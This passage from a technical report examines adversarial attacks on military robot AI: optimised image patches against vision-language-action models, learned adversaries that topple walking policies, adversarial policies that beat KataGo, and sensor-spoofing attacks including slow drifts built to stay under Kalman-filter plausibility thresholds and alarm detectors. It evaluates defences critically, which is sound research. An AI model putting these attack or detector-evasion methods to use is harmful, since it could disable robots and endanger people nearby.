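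The program alternately improves the patch and the encoder, a little at a time. Because the patch carries over from one batch of images to the next, each round needs far fewer attack steps than ten-step PGD. Every 1,000 rounds, the program restarts the patch from random noise so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore just one pattern.

The table shows the share of tasks that OpenVLA completed, averaged over the four LIBERO sets. The last two patches come from the 2024 study by Taowen Wang and colleagues.

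| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random noise | 53% | 73% |
| Embedding disruption | 0% | 34% |
| Patch that enlarges errors in movement | 3% | 22% |
| Patch that misdirects the hand | 3% | 39% |

Random noise no longer affects the retrained model, but it still fails about two times in three under the optimised patch. The failure rate also varies widely between task sets. Under the embedding disruption patch, the retrained model completed 61 per cent of tasks in the Spatial set but only 9 per cent in the Long set, where it completed 51 per cent without a patch. Long tasks give the patch more chances to cause an error that the robot can't recover from.

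Xu and colleagues also point out that the program doesn't know where objects are, so it sometimes places the patch over an important one. The encoder then learns to produce the same output as if the object were visible. They warn only that this could reduce the encoder's performance, but on a military robot the worry would be that the encoder's output represents a hidden object as clearly visible.

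All these tests took place in simulation, and Xu and colleagues do not report optimising a new patch against the retrained encoder, as an enemy with a captured robot would.

### Results against a new patch

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this missing test on OpenVLA-OFT in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. They attacked each hardened model twice, first with patches optimised against the original model and then with new ones optimised against the hardened model. Each of the robot's two cameras had its own patch. The last row of the table shows their own proposed defence.

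| Defence | Goal set, old patches | Goal set, new patches | Long set, old patches | Long set, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues' retraining | 96% | 85% | 85% | 44% |
| Retraining borrowed from other tasks | 95% | 81% | 79% | 47% |

On the shorter tasks, the defence clearly survives a redesigned attack. On the long ones, new patches cut the success rate of Xu and colleagues' method by almost half, to 44 per cent, which is still far better than 10 per cent. A buyer who saw only the results with old patches would expect the robot to fail about one long task in seven under attack, but with new patches it fails more than half of them.

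For the older OpenVLA, the same study reports success rates of 60 per cent on the Goal set and 28 per cent on the Long set, using Xu and colleagues' defence and attack. Xu and colleagues reported 26 and 9 per cent. It is unclear why the figures differ so much, so it is hard to say how well the defence works on that model.

Xu and colleagues' retrained encoder learned to resist patches built in one way but gained hardly any protection from another kind. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch to attract the attention that the model uses to choose its movements. This patch cut the success rate of OpenVLA with the retrained encoder to 3 per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO sets.

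Their own defence, SARF, also retrains only the image encoder. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, processes the clean image, while the model being retrained processes the disturbed one. The second model is trained to match the direction of the teacher's embeddings, the parts of the image the teacher attends to when producing movements, and the relations between the parts that matter for the instruction.

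Most of SARF's robustness comes from the attention term. On the Spatial set, SARF completed 83 per cent of tasks under the attention patch, but only about 13 per cent when Zhang and colleagues left that term out. Matching the embeddings mainly protects ordinary performance. Leaving it out lowered the success rate with no patch from 86 to 68 per cent.

Over all four sets, the SARF-trained model completed 71 per cent of tasks under an attention patch optimised against it, compared with 77 per cent with no patch. This is the strongest simulated result for a VLA defence here, and the small loss is a little surprising. The new patch used the same objective as the old one, which targets the attention that SARF trains the model to hold steady. An attacker who knew this might target something else, such as the movements themselves. Zhang and colleagues list attacks by outside groups as future work.

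The comparison with Xu and colleagues' method is also less independent than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues probably copied the older defence's average failure rates instead of repeating the tests. For the attacks that both papers cover, all 20 averages are identical to those Xu and colleagues published, although many of the quoted margins differ.

### Hardened models on a real arm

SARF was also tested on a real PiPER arm, with 100 attempts at each of three tasks. The original model succeeded 72 per cent of the time without a patch and 23 per cent with a printed attention patch in view. With the same patch, Xu and colleagues' defence raised the success rate to 41 per cent and SARF raised it to 65 per cent. The attack was weaker than in simulation, where the original model failed every time. The hardened models were tested against the same patch as the original model, so the experiment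 doesn't show how well an enemy's new patch would work against them. There are also no results for the hardened models without a patch, so the defence's effect on the real arm's normal performance is unknown.

A developer who adapts a VLA model to a new task normally has to repeat the adversarial training for it. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* instead reuses adversarial training from two other tasks. The method records how much each weight in the encoder changed during that training, averages the changes across the two tasks, and adds the result to the new model's encoder. The two sets of changes partly cancel out in the average, so the method scales it up by about a third to restore the typical size of a single set. Without this scaling, success against new patches fell from 81 to 61 per cent on the Goal set and from 47 to 29 per cent on the Long set.

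In four tasks on the PiPER arm, this time running π0, a printed embedding disruption patch cut success from 68 to 20 per cent. Borrowed changes raised it to 46 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for full adversarial training on the task itself. In principle, an army could therefore protect a newly trained skill in minutes, provided that both models started from the same encoder. However, borrowed changes also carry over the gaps in the method that produced them. Under the attention patch, OpenVLA completed at most 2 per cent of tasks with changes from Xu and colleagues' method, but 72 per cent of the Goal set and 43 per cent of the Long set with changes from SARF.

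Zhang and colleagues do not describe re-optimising the printed patches for the hardened models in this experiment. The two PiPER studies also share most of their authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Training against many kinds of disturbance

A battlefield robot also has to cope with damaged cameras, garbled orders and motors that don't move exactly as commanded. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested VLA models against 17 such disturbances and found that movement errors lowered performance the most. Random errors of 2.5 per cent of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52 per cent, and errors of 5 per cent made it fail every time.

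RobustVLA applies the min-max objective to the model's inputs and to the movements it outputs. For movements, it finds the small change to a demonstrated movement that raises the loss most and trains the model to fit both the original and the changed version. For inputs, it trains the model to produce the same movement when the image or instruction has changed but the task hasn't. It also trains the model on the worst pixel changes PGD finds with ε set to 8.

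With so many kinds of disturbance, the program has to decide which one to practise next. It picks the one with the highest value of

*r* + α √( log *n* / *m* )

where *r* is the extra loss that the disturbance causes, *n* is the number of training steps so far and *m* is how often the program has already chosen that disturbance. After 100 steps and with α equal to 1, a disturbance chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 0.3 and one chosen twice gets 1.5. The program therefore concentrates on harmful disturbances but keeps returning to neglected ones.

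This raised π0's average success rate over the 17 disturbances from 63 to 77 per cent, while its rate without disturbance fell by only half a percentage point. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances gave 62 per cent, slightly worse than no extra training, so the choice of disturbance seems to matter a great deal. The gains varied widely. Success rose from 21 to 94 per cent with dead pixels, but only from 37 to 41 per cent when an outside force pushed the arm, which the training had not included.

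Guo and colleagues also tested π0 and RobustVLA on a real FR5 arm, after training them on 25 demonstrations of one task. Both succeeded every time under normal conditions. With disturbances such as a neon light, miscalibrated motors or badly transcribed speech, π0 succeeded 38 per cent of the time and RobustVLA 93 per cent. The researchers left out external forces to avoid damaging the arm, although a humanoid in a crowded building would meet them constantly.

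*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 disturbances and no optimised attack. It trains the model first on increasingly severe disturbances to the instruction, then on disturbances to the image, and finally on clean data to recover its accuracy.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, included in training | 47% | 68% |
| Instruction, left out of training | 45% | 56% |
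| Image, included in training | 47% | 51% |
| Image, left out of training | 69% | 69% |

The method helps a lot with garbled or misleading text, even kinds not seen in training, but barely helps with images. On a real AIRBOT arm, success under disturbances rose from 31 to 66 out of 100 attempts, with most of the gain coming from attempts with extra text in the instruction. Without disturbances, success fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, too small a difference to mean much.

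Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on OpenVLA, and their results show that protection depends heavily on what the training contains. When the colours in the image changed, the model completed 69 per cent of tasks with STRONG-VLA and 38 per cent with RobustVLA. Under strong random noise, it completed 1 per cent with STRONG-VLA and 61 per cent with RobustVLA. A military user would need to know which disturbance to expect to choose safely between them.

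The main results for both methods come from tests with fixed kinds of disturbance, not from an attacker who has studied the hardened model. They show that a robot can become more dependable in bad conditions, but they are weak evidence that it would resist an enemy's patch.

### Training data for a military robot

To train a recognition network adversarially, an army needs labelled pictures taken from the height and angle of the robot's cameras. They should show its own soldiers, enemy soldiers and civilians in smoke, darkness, rain and half-ruined rooms. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool with altered versions of these pictures, but can't prepare it to recognise a uniform that none of them shows. It also tends to need more data than ordinary training. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on many millions of artificial pictures as well as the original 50,000. An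 army could generate artificial pictures too, but their realism would be limited by what it knows about enemy equipment.

The public data for training VLA models is a poor match for the work of a military humanoid. The Open X-Embodiment collection covers 22 types of robot, according to Li and colleagues, but most of its demonstrations show arms handling ordinary objects, not a humanoid carrying a casualty or opening a damaged door. Guo and colleagues note that laboratory demonstrations are expensive to collect and cover few situations. On the FR5 arm, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 50 raised π0's success under disturbances from 38 to 60 per cent, but 100 demonstrations raised it only to 65. Foundation's claim that its system can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations is therefore little evidence of how the robot would perform under attack.

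Xu and colleagues' method has the advantage of not requiring recordings of the correct movement. It compares the encoder's output for the same image with and without a patch, so the encoder could be trained on ordinary footage from patrols and exercises, together with the instructions the robot was following. Methods that train the whole model need complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through the task.

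The hardest data to get are samples of the attacks the enemy will use. Before a war, an army can train only on attacks its own engineers invent, and the results with the attention patch show how little that may help against a different design. During a war, it can add the patterns it finds to the training data, but the enemy can print a new one while the engineers are retraining and testing the network.

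## Adversarial training of walking and balance policies

A simulator can generate as many steps and falls as developers want for training a walking policy, so they don't need labelled pictures. But the worst disturbance is harder to find for a walking policy than for a single picture, because each error changes later sensor readings.

Developers therefore usually replace the search used for images with a learned adversary, like the one that toppled ANYmal, and train the robot and the adversary alternately.

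### The min-max problem over a whole walk

Suppose the adversary can falsify the robot's readings. At each step *t*,

*a*(*t*) = π( *s*(*t*) + δ(*t*) ), with ‖δ(*t*)‖ ≤ ε

where *s*(*t*) is the robot's true state, such as its joint angles, tilt and speed, δ(*t*) is the error that the adversary adds, π is the walking policy and *a*(*t*) is the action it chooses. The next state depends on the action and the true state, because a false reading doesn't change the physics. Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues defined this process in 2020 and called it a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy receives the true state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

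"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" (2020) proves two results that matter for training policies to withstand false sensor readings. If the policy stays fixed, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the methods that teach a robot to walk can also train a network to make it fall. However, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state, because a robot with a false reading can't tell which of several states it is in. Memory can help, since a policy that also receives earlier readings may be able to detect that the latest one doesn't fit them.

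An adversary can also alter the action after the policy has chosen it, as Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor proposed in 2019, or push the robot's body. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used pushes in 2017 to train simulated walkers. In the simplest version of all three, the robot earns a reward *r*(*t*) at every step and the adversary loses the same amount:

maximise over π: minimum over ν of the average of Σ γᵗ *r*(*t*)

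Here ν is the adversary's policy, and γ again makes later steps count for less. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. He proved that, if there are finitely many states and actions and both sides know the true state, neither side loses anything by committing to its policy first.

Neural networks trained in turn against each other have no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always trains against the opponent's latest habit switches from paper to rock to scissors and back to paper, without becoming harder to beat. A robot could similarly learn to resist pushes from the left, then lose that skill while learning to resist pushes from the right.

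### Comparison with domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws its disturbances at random, so it improves a policy's average result more than its worst one. The sway model from the section on balance attacks shows how large the difference can be. In that model, the policy removed 10 per cent of the sway at each swing, so well-timed pushes of 0.5 degrees built up towards 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 degrees, past the 4.5 degrees at which the robot fell. If the policy had removed 12 per cent, the same pushes could not have tilted the robot more than 0.5 ÷ 0.12, or about 4.2 degrees, and it would have stayed up.

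Under random pushes, this improvement lowers the typical lean only from 1.15 to 1.05 degrees. The robot almost never falls either way, so random training provides very little signal for improving the policy. Against an adversary, the same improvement takes the robot from falling every time to never falling.

Domain randomisation still has advantages over adversarial training. It takes less computation because there is no second network to train, and developers can match its range to errors they have measured on real robots. Adversarial training may also use training time on combinations of errors that would hardly ever occur without an enemy.

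### How the Unitree G1 study trained its robot

The most detailed study of this kind on a humanoid is *Keep on Going*, by Yang Zhang, Zhanxiang Cao and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lenovo. They released a first version in July 2025 and published the final one in March 2026. They trained two kinds of policy for the Unitree G1, one that walks over rough ground and one that copies recorded human movements such as dancing. The walking policy sets target angles for 29 joints 50 times a second. It has 217 inputs, 121 of which are the heights of points in a 1-metre square around the robot.

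The adversary can disturb both the policy's inputs and the robot's movements. It can shift the measured tilt by about 3 degrees in each direction, the joint angles by just under 1 degree and the ground heights by 2.5 centimetres. It can also alter the target angles slightly and change each motor's torque by up to 5 per cent. These errors are small, and a worn robot might have several at once. The tilt limit is close to the one at which false readings and altered commands toppled ANYmal.

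In slightly simplified notation, the adversary's reward at each step is

*F* + 0.5 *θ*² + 0.1 *ω*² + 0.5 *v*² − λ *b*

where *F* is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, *θ* is how far the body tips, *ω* is how fast it is tipping and *v* is its vertical speed. The last term is a penalty for each attacked step, because *b* is 1 if the adversary attacks and 0 if it does nothing. With λ at 0.1, the value used for the walking policy, ten attacked steps (a fifth of a second) cost as much as a fall earns.

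The adversary therefore has to learn when to attack as well as how. In simulation, it attacked more often when the task was harder. As the robot moved from flat ground to a staircase, the adversary concentrated its attacks on the moment the robot prepared to climb, and a few were enough to make it fall.

The robot has a separate reward with 18 terms for things like following the commanded speed, lifting its feet and keeping its arms near their normal position. An adversary that was rewarded with the exact negative of this could score well by making the robot hold its arms awkwardly. The ANYmal researchers had met a similar problem when their adversary made the robot walk badly instead of making it fall. The Shanghai team therefore trained the adversary to maximise its own expected reward minus the robot's, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They argue that a zero-sum adversary may stop improving,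 and that a robot trained against a weak adversary learns to resist only that adversary.

Training starts with a policy that can already walk and an adversary with random weights. The two train in alternating turns of 100 updates, each while the other is held fixed. The adversary goes first and learns to make the robot fall, and then the robot's policy learns to keep it upright. This cycle probably runs about 30 times for the walking policy, if the 6,000 iterations listed in the appendix include both sides. The adversary also has a smoothness penalty like the one in the ANYmal study.

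The adversary also receives information an enemy would not normally have, such as the exact friction of the ground and the strength of each motor. This should make it more dangerous than an enemy working within the same limits. The robot doesn't need the adversary after training, so the defence requires no extra computing in the field.

### Why constant attack makes a robot over-cautious

An adversary without the penalty would attack at every step, which can teach the robot to be too careful. Suppose a fast gait on flat ground earns 10 points with accurate readings and 6 with false ones, while a careful gait earns 7 with either. If the readings are always false, the careful gait earns more, so the robot learns to use it everywhere. When nobody is attacking, it then earns 3 points less on every flat stretch than the fast gait would. A selective adversary seldom attacks on flat ground, where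 attacks rarely cause a fall, so the robot keeps its fast gait there and learns to be careful on the stairs.

The simulated results fit this explanation. *Keep on Going* compares policies trained at four levels of disturbance and then tested without any. As the training level rose, the constantly attacked policies lost more of their ordinary performance than either the selectively attacked policies or those trained with domain randomisation. With the policy that copies movements, performance improved as the penalty λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then declined as λ rose further to 10, because the adversary attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much.

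The penalty is a good way to train a robot, but it wouldn't constrain a real enemy. An intruder in the robot's software could falsify every reading for as long as he liked, and might attack less often only to avoid detection. The researchers describe the constant attacker as the stronger of the two.

### Results in simulation

The table shows success rates in simulation, with the walking and movement-copying tasks reported together.

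| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97% | 96% |

The randomised policy (middle row) was trained with the same kinds of disturbance, within the same limits, as the learned attack used. It withstood them 94 per cent of the time when they were random, but never when an adversary chose them. A developer who tested only with random disturbances would see a difference of 3 percentage points between the last two policies, which could easily be due to chance.

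The paper gives no success rate under learned attack for the policies trained under constant attack, so the table doesn't show whether the selective method is better at its main purpose. It also doesn't state how many simulated runs the percentages are based on, so readers can't calculate a proper confidence interval. More importantly, it doesn't report training a new adversary against the finished policy. The 96 per cent may therefore measure how well the robot resists an adversary it has already practised against.

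Without disturbances, the adversarially trained policy followed the commanded speed more closely than the randomised policy, with an average error of 0.19 metres per second compared with 0.25. Image classifiers trained to be robust have usually lost some accuracy on ordinary images. A walking policy may avoid this loss because correcting small errors quickly is part of walking well. Some of the improvement may also come from extra training, since the adversarial training started from a policy that could already walk.

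### Tests on the real robot

The Shanghai team then tested the walking policies on a real G1 on five kinds of terrain, including 22-degree slopes and stairs with 16-centimetre steps. They ran five groups of ten trials on each terrain. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by treating the 50 trials on each terrain as independent attempts that either succeeded or failed.

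| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% (40–67) | 90% (79–96) |
| Stairs | 47% (34–61) | 84% (71–92) |
| Gravel | 71% (57–82) | 93% (82–97) |
| Sand | 73% (59–83) | 90% (79–96) |
| Grass | 82% (69–90) | 95% (85–98) |

The improvement on slopes and stairs is too large to be due to chance if the trials were fair. The gains on sand and grass are less certain because their intervals overlap. The average success rate over the five terrains rose from 65 to 90 per cent, an increase of 25 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 38 per cent, which the researchers give as 40 per cent.

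These intervals are probably too narrow because trials with the same robot on the same staircase are not fully independent. Some of the published percentages, such as 47 and 93, also can't come from 50 attempts that each succeed or fail, so the researchers may have given partial credit or averaged the results in some other way.

In the second test, the robot had to copy 120 seconds of energetic dancing. Under the randomised policy, its errors built up until it lost its balance after 65 seconds. Under the adversarially trained policy, it finished the dance, with 32 per cent less error in its joint angles. The researchers describe only one such comparison. If each policy danced once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adversarially trained policy's chance of finishing is about 3 to 100 per cent.

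Nobody attacked the robot in either test. The results show that training against an adversary made it better at crossing rough ground and following a movement, which would be useful for carrying supplies upstairs to soldiers. They don't show whether the real G1 would stay upright if an intruder falsified its tilt readings. The ANYmal researchers tested their repaired robot against false readings on hardware, so the evidence of resistance to attack is better for the four-legged robot than for the humanoid.

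The limits used in training matter here too. The G1 maps the ground with a Livox Mid-360 lidar on its head. Sato and colleagues found that ordinary flooding can get past this lidar's weak pulse check. A robot trained to tolerate ground-height errors of a few centimetres has had no practice with a map that is missing a staircase.

### Robot dogs and other humanoids

*Sensor Adversarial Robustness Training for Robot Dogs under Perception Attacks*, by Manuel, Norton and colleagues, describes a simpler approach that doesn't need a second network as the adversary. The US Defense Department funded the work, in which a robot dog has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The policy under attack sets the robot's speed and direction, and a separate controller moves its legs. At each attacked time step, the program picks an unsafe movement and uses the policy's gradient to change the sensor readings,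 in a single update, so that the policy's output moves towards that movement. During retraining, the policy receives a mixture of clean and attacked readings, which should help it keep its skill when it isn't under attack.

After retraining, the robot completed 92 of 100 tasks under this attack (95 per cent interval 85 to 96), more than it did with the original policy. Manuel and colleagues contradict themselves about how the original policy performed with random noise. They report that it succeeded every time, but later describe 92 per cent as higher than its result with random noise. They also don't name the robot or state whether they used a real one.

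The 92 per cent figure is therefore only weak evidence of protection. One-step training can fail against attacks that take several steps, as it did with image classifiers. The attack is also calculated to produce the worst reading at each moment, without accounting for later ones, so it misses the slow build-up of errors that makes attacks on a moving robot distinctive.

In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, Jiyuan Shi, Xinzhe Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate policies for a humanoid's upper and lower body against each other. The legs have to follow speed commands while the arms and torso move in ways that make balancing harder. This should suit a robot that carries casualties or swings heavy boxes, since its load will pull it off balance in much the same way. The training doesn't prepare the robot for false sensor readings.

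### Adversarial policies in Go

All these robots have trained for one fairly simple aim, such as staying upright or getting past obstacles. A robot that has to outmanoeuvre an enemy faces a harder problem. The best evidence on how adversarial training works in such contests comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround and capture each other's.

Gleave and colleagues' contorted blockers had beaten simulated runners that were not especially good at their game, so better players might have resisted the attack. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched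 far enough ahead to play better than any human.

The adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary also won some games against other strong programs it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the trick themselves.

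KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions that contained such rings. This stopped the original adversary from winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds, much as in the G1 study. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board.

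The table shows how new attackers fared. Search is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and about 64 are enough for it to play better than any human.

| Defence | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
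| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs had learned to resist only particular versions of the trick. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the Go program KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, given a modest amount of search. But a separately trained attacker, which never had access to the intermediate versions, learned to beat it with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. Most of the new attackers still used a ring of stones, with a different shape or different stones inside it, which a human who had learned to spot one ring could easily recognise.

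In the attack that did not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not take one back under the rules. The attacker started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring, which let it find a different weakness. A tester who always starts from the last successful attack may therefore keep finding variations of it and miss other weaknesses.

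Tseng and colleagues found that the defences still increased the computing needed for a successful attack, and that training against any fixed attack took little computing. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Extra search also helped considerably against the separately trained attacker, though less against the last one in the series. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require ways of finding them that use much less computing.

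### What Go implies for tactical decisions

Go should be an easier case than war, because the rules are fixed, each side has a limited choice of moves, both sides see the whole board, and KataGo is far better than any human. If adversarial training can't fix one well-understood weakness in KataGo, a robot's tactical software will probably have weaknesses too, even if it beats every opponent in the army's simulator.

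The comparison with Go is less worrying for balance. The adversaries of ANYmal and the G1 can introduce only small errors, and the robot has one main failure to avoid, which is falling. After its repair, ANYmal withstood new adversaries within the tested limits, while none of the defended Go programs did. An opponent in Go can make any legal move, and an opponent in a fight can do anything physically possible, so no small ε limits how unfamiliar the situation becomes. Success in training a robot to stay upright is therefore little evidence that the same method will teach it when to enter a building or whether to follow a retreating soldier.

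An enemy would still have to find the weakness. The Go attackers could submit any position to the program's network and read its output, and they played a very large number of practice games. The separately trained attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one 2017-model processor before it won most games at a moderate level of search. A state can easily afford that, but it would also need a copy of the robot's software and a realistic simulator of the fight.

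A trick may spread quickly once someone has found it. The Go experts needed no computer to use the ring attack, and soldiers might need only a short briefing to learn that a certain kind of robot always follows a man who crawls. The Go results suggest that retraining against a known trick would take fairly little compute, but a robot without a radio link would keep the old software.

Longer search is also less practical for a robot than for a Go program. KataGo can compute the exact board position that follows each move. A robot would have to predict an enemy soldier's next action from a partial view of a room, in a second or two, and searching further ahead from a wrong prediction could make its decision worse.

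Armies could make tactical software harder to exploit by training it against varied opponents instead of copies of itself. Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising but did not test it in Go. Armies could also give different robots differently trained policies, so that an attack practised on a captured robot might not work on another. This would help less if all the policies came from similar training, since the original ring attack won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer without practising against it. For now, it seems safer to let learned software control a robot's footing and have a person decide whether it enters a building.

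## Checks and fallbacks while the robot is operating

Adversarial training doesn't cover every attack, and an army can't retrain a robot in the middle of a patrol. But it can install software that checks the robot's readings as they arrive and switches to safer behaviour when the readings look wrong. These checks may catch attacks that nobody thought of during training. They can also stop the robot unnecessarily, and an enemy who knows about them can trigger them on purpose.

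### Testing a reading against a prediction

Most state estimators use a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps many times a second. It predicts the robot's state from the last estimate and the inertial readings, then corrects the prediction with a reading from another sensor. Before the correction, it usually tests whether the reading is plausible. For a single quantity, such as sideways position, the test is

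χ² = (*z* − *p*)² / (*P* + *R*)

where *z* is the reading, *p* is the prediction, and *P* and *R* are their variances (the squares of their typical errors). Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, give 3.841 as the usual threshold, which an honest reading exceeds about 5 per cent of the time. The filter discards a reading that scores higher, or gives it less weight.

Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 0.3 metres and the lidar's position by 0.4 metres, so *P* + *R* is 0.25. A reading 1.2 metres from the prediction scores 5.76, and the filter rejects it. A reading 0.8 metres away scores 2.56, so the filter accepts it and moves its estimate by *P* / (*P* + *R*), or 36 per cent, of the gap. If the reading is false, the estimate moves 29 centimetres in the wrong direction.

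Walking robots use the same kind of test on their feet, since a planted foot should not move over the ground. In *Adaptive Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2025), the filter on a real four-legged robot relies on a foot that fails the test about as little as on a foot in the air. Teng, Mueller and Sreenath (2021), in *Legged Robot State Estimation in Slippery Environments Using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter*, warn that such methods can fail if a slip is large or long. They gave the biped Cassie a camera that measures speed, so its filter had another reading to use when a foot slipped.

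A second sensor can expose a false reading. If a spoofed lidar scan implies that the robot has jumped 2 metres sideways, but the inertial unit measured no sharp acceleration, the scan is probably false. If the camera detects a man in a doorway and the lidar detects nothing there, one of them is wrong. The robot may be unable to determine which, but it can slow down and take new readings.

### One object that deceives two sensors

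This comparison assumes that an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption on self-driving car software in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. With full knowledge of the software, they made objects that the camera and lidar recognition networks both missed in more than 90 per cent of attempts on recorded driving scenes.

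Cao and colleagues then printed some of the objects. A lidar on a real vehicle recorded an ordinary cube in 99 frames, and the software detected it in 84 of them. The lidar recorded an altered cube in 108 frames, and the software detected it in one. On a miniature road, the software for both sensors missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cube in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. They did not test the complete attack on a real car.

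The lidar's pulses still bounced off the altered cube, and only the recognition network failed to identify an obstacle. A humanoid programmed not to walk into any solid cluster of points, even one its software can't label, might therefore have stopped. This rule would also stop the robot for tall grass or a hanging curtain, and it would not help if an attacker flooded the lidar.

Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but they expect this to make the attack harder, not prevent it. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a passive object designed to fool lidar, camera and radar at once. Another *SoK*, a 2026 review by Khan, Islam and Hasan, covers 48 studies on self-driving cars. It found that few researchers had attacked the software that combines the sensors' data, and it lists defences that check whether the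 sensors agree as a research gap. The review excludes other robots, whose sensors and software often differ from a car's.

### Slow drifts

An attacker can also pass the plausibility test by keeping each false reading close to the prediction. Shen and colleagues tested this by feeding false satellite positions to Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that also uses lidar and inertial data. In 71 per cent of cases, even the most effective false signals moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, so combining sensors helped.

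In a few cases, however, the error passed 2 metres. The filter's prediction was highly uncertain at those moments, so it gave the false signals more weight, the error grew exponentially, and the filter began to reject the correct lidar readings as outliers. In the earlier example, if the prediction's typical error grows from 0.3 to 1.2 metres, the filter accepts readings up to 2.5 metres away and moves 90 per cent of the way towards them. When the attack had well-chosen settings and up to two minutes to exploit such a moment, it caused enough error to take the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on each of six recorded drives.

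Very slow drifts also add up. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), false signals shifted the reported positions of simulated drones by at most 1 centimetre a second, producing a 3.6-metre error over 400-second flights. Trusted position references limited the error to about half a metre. A humanoid could use a doorway that the army has surveyed as such a reference.

These attacks send a robot to the wrong place, but a similar one could make a biped fall. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, studied machines that are unstable unless a controller keeps correcting them. Their attacker falsifies the sensor readings so that the machine appears to behave normally while it is actually moving the way it would naturally fall. The difference between the false readings and the real motion starts very small and then grows by itself.

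With the figures used earlier for a humanoid, a gap of 0.1 degrees that doubles every fifth of a second reaches 3.2 degrees in one second, enough to tip the robot over the edge of its foot. The readings show an upright robot throughout. Khazraei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright. In 1,000 simulated runs with a car, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it. They also found that better control makes the attack harder to detect, which is a problem for robots that need excellent balance.

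The attacker needs a good model of how the robot moves and has to falsify the camera images and the other sensor readings consistently. Someone outside the robot with only a lamp and a loudspeaker could hardly do that. An intruder in the robot's main computer might, so it would help to wire a second tilt sensor to a separate computer that the intruder can't reach.

The alarm threshold also affects how much an attacker can do undetected. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) recommends setting it as low as possible, although a low threshold causes more false alarms.

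### Detecting adversarial inputs

Camera images need a different test because no simple formula predicts the next image. A detector of adversarial inputs checks for signs that an attacker has altered the image, such as unusual textures or unusual activity inside the recognition network.

In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov argue that adversarial inputs are much easier to detect than to block. Making a network robust reduces its performance and still leaves it open to other attacks. A fragile network can serve as an early warning if the rest of the system can respond in some other way.

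In a position paper, Cambridge researchers describe their own design, the Taboo Trap. Developers choose certain patterns of activity inside the network and train it to avoid them on ordinary images. An altered image tends to push the network into unfamiliar activity, and if the forbidden patterns appear often enough, the software raises an alarm. Each robot can have its own forbidden patterns, so an attack that an enemy has practised on a captured robot may set off the alarm on another. The paper gives no detection rates.

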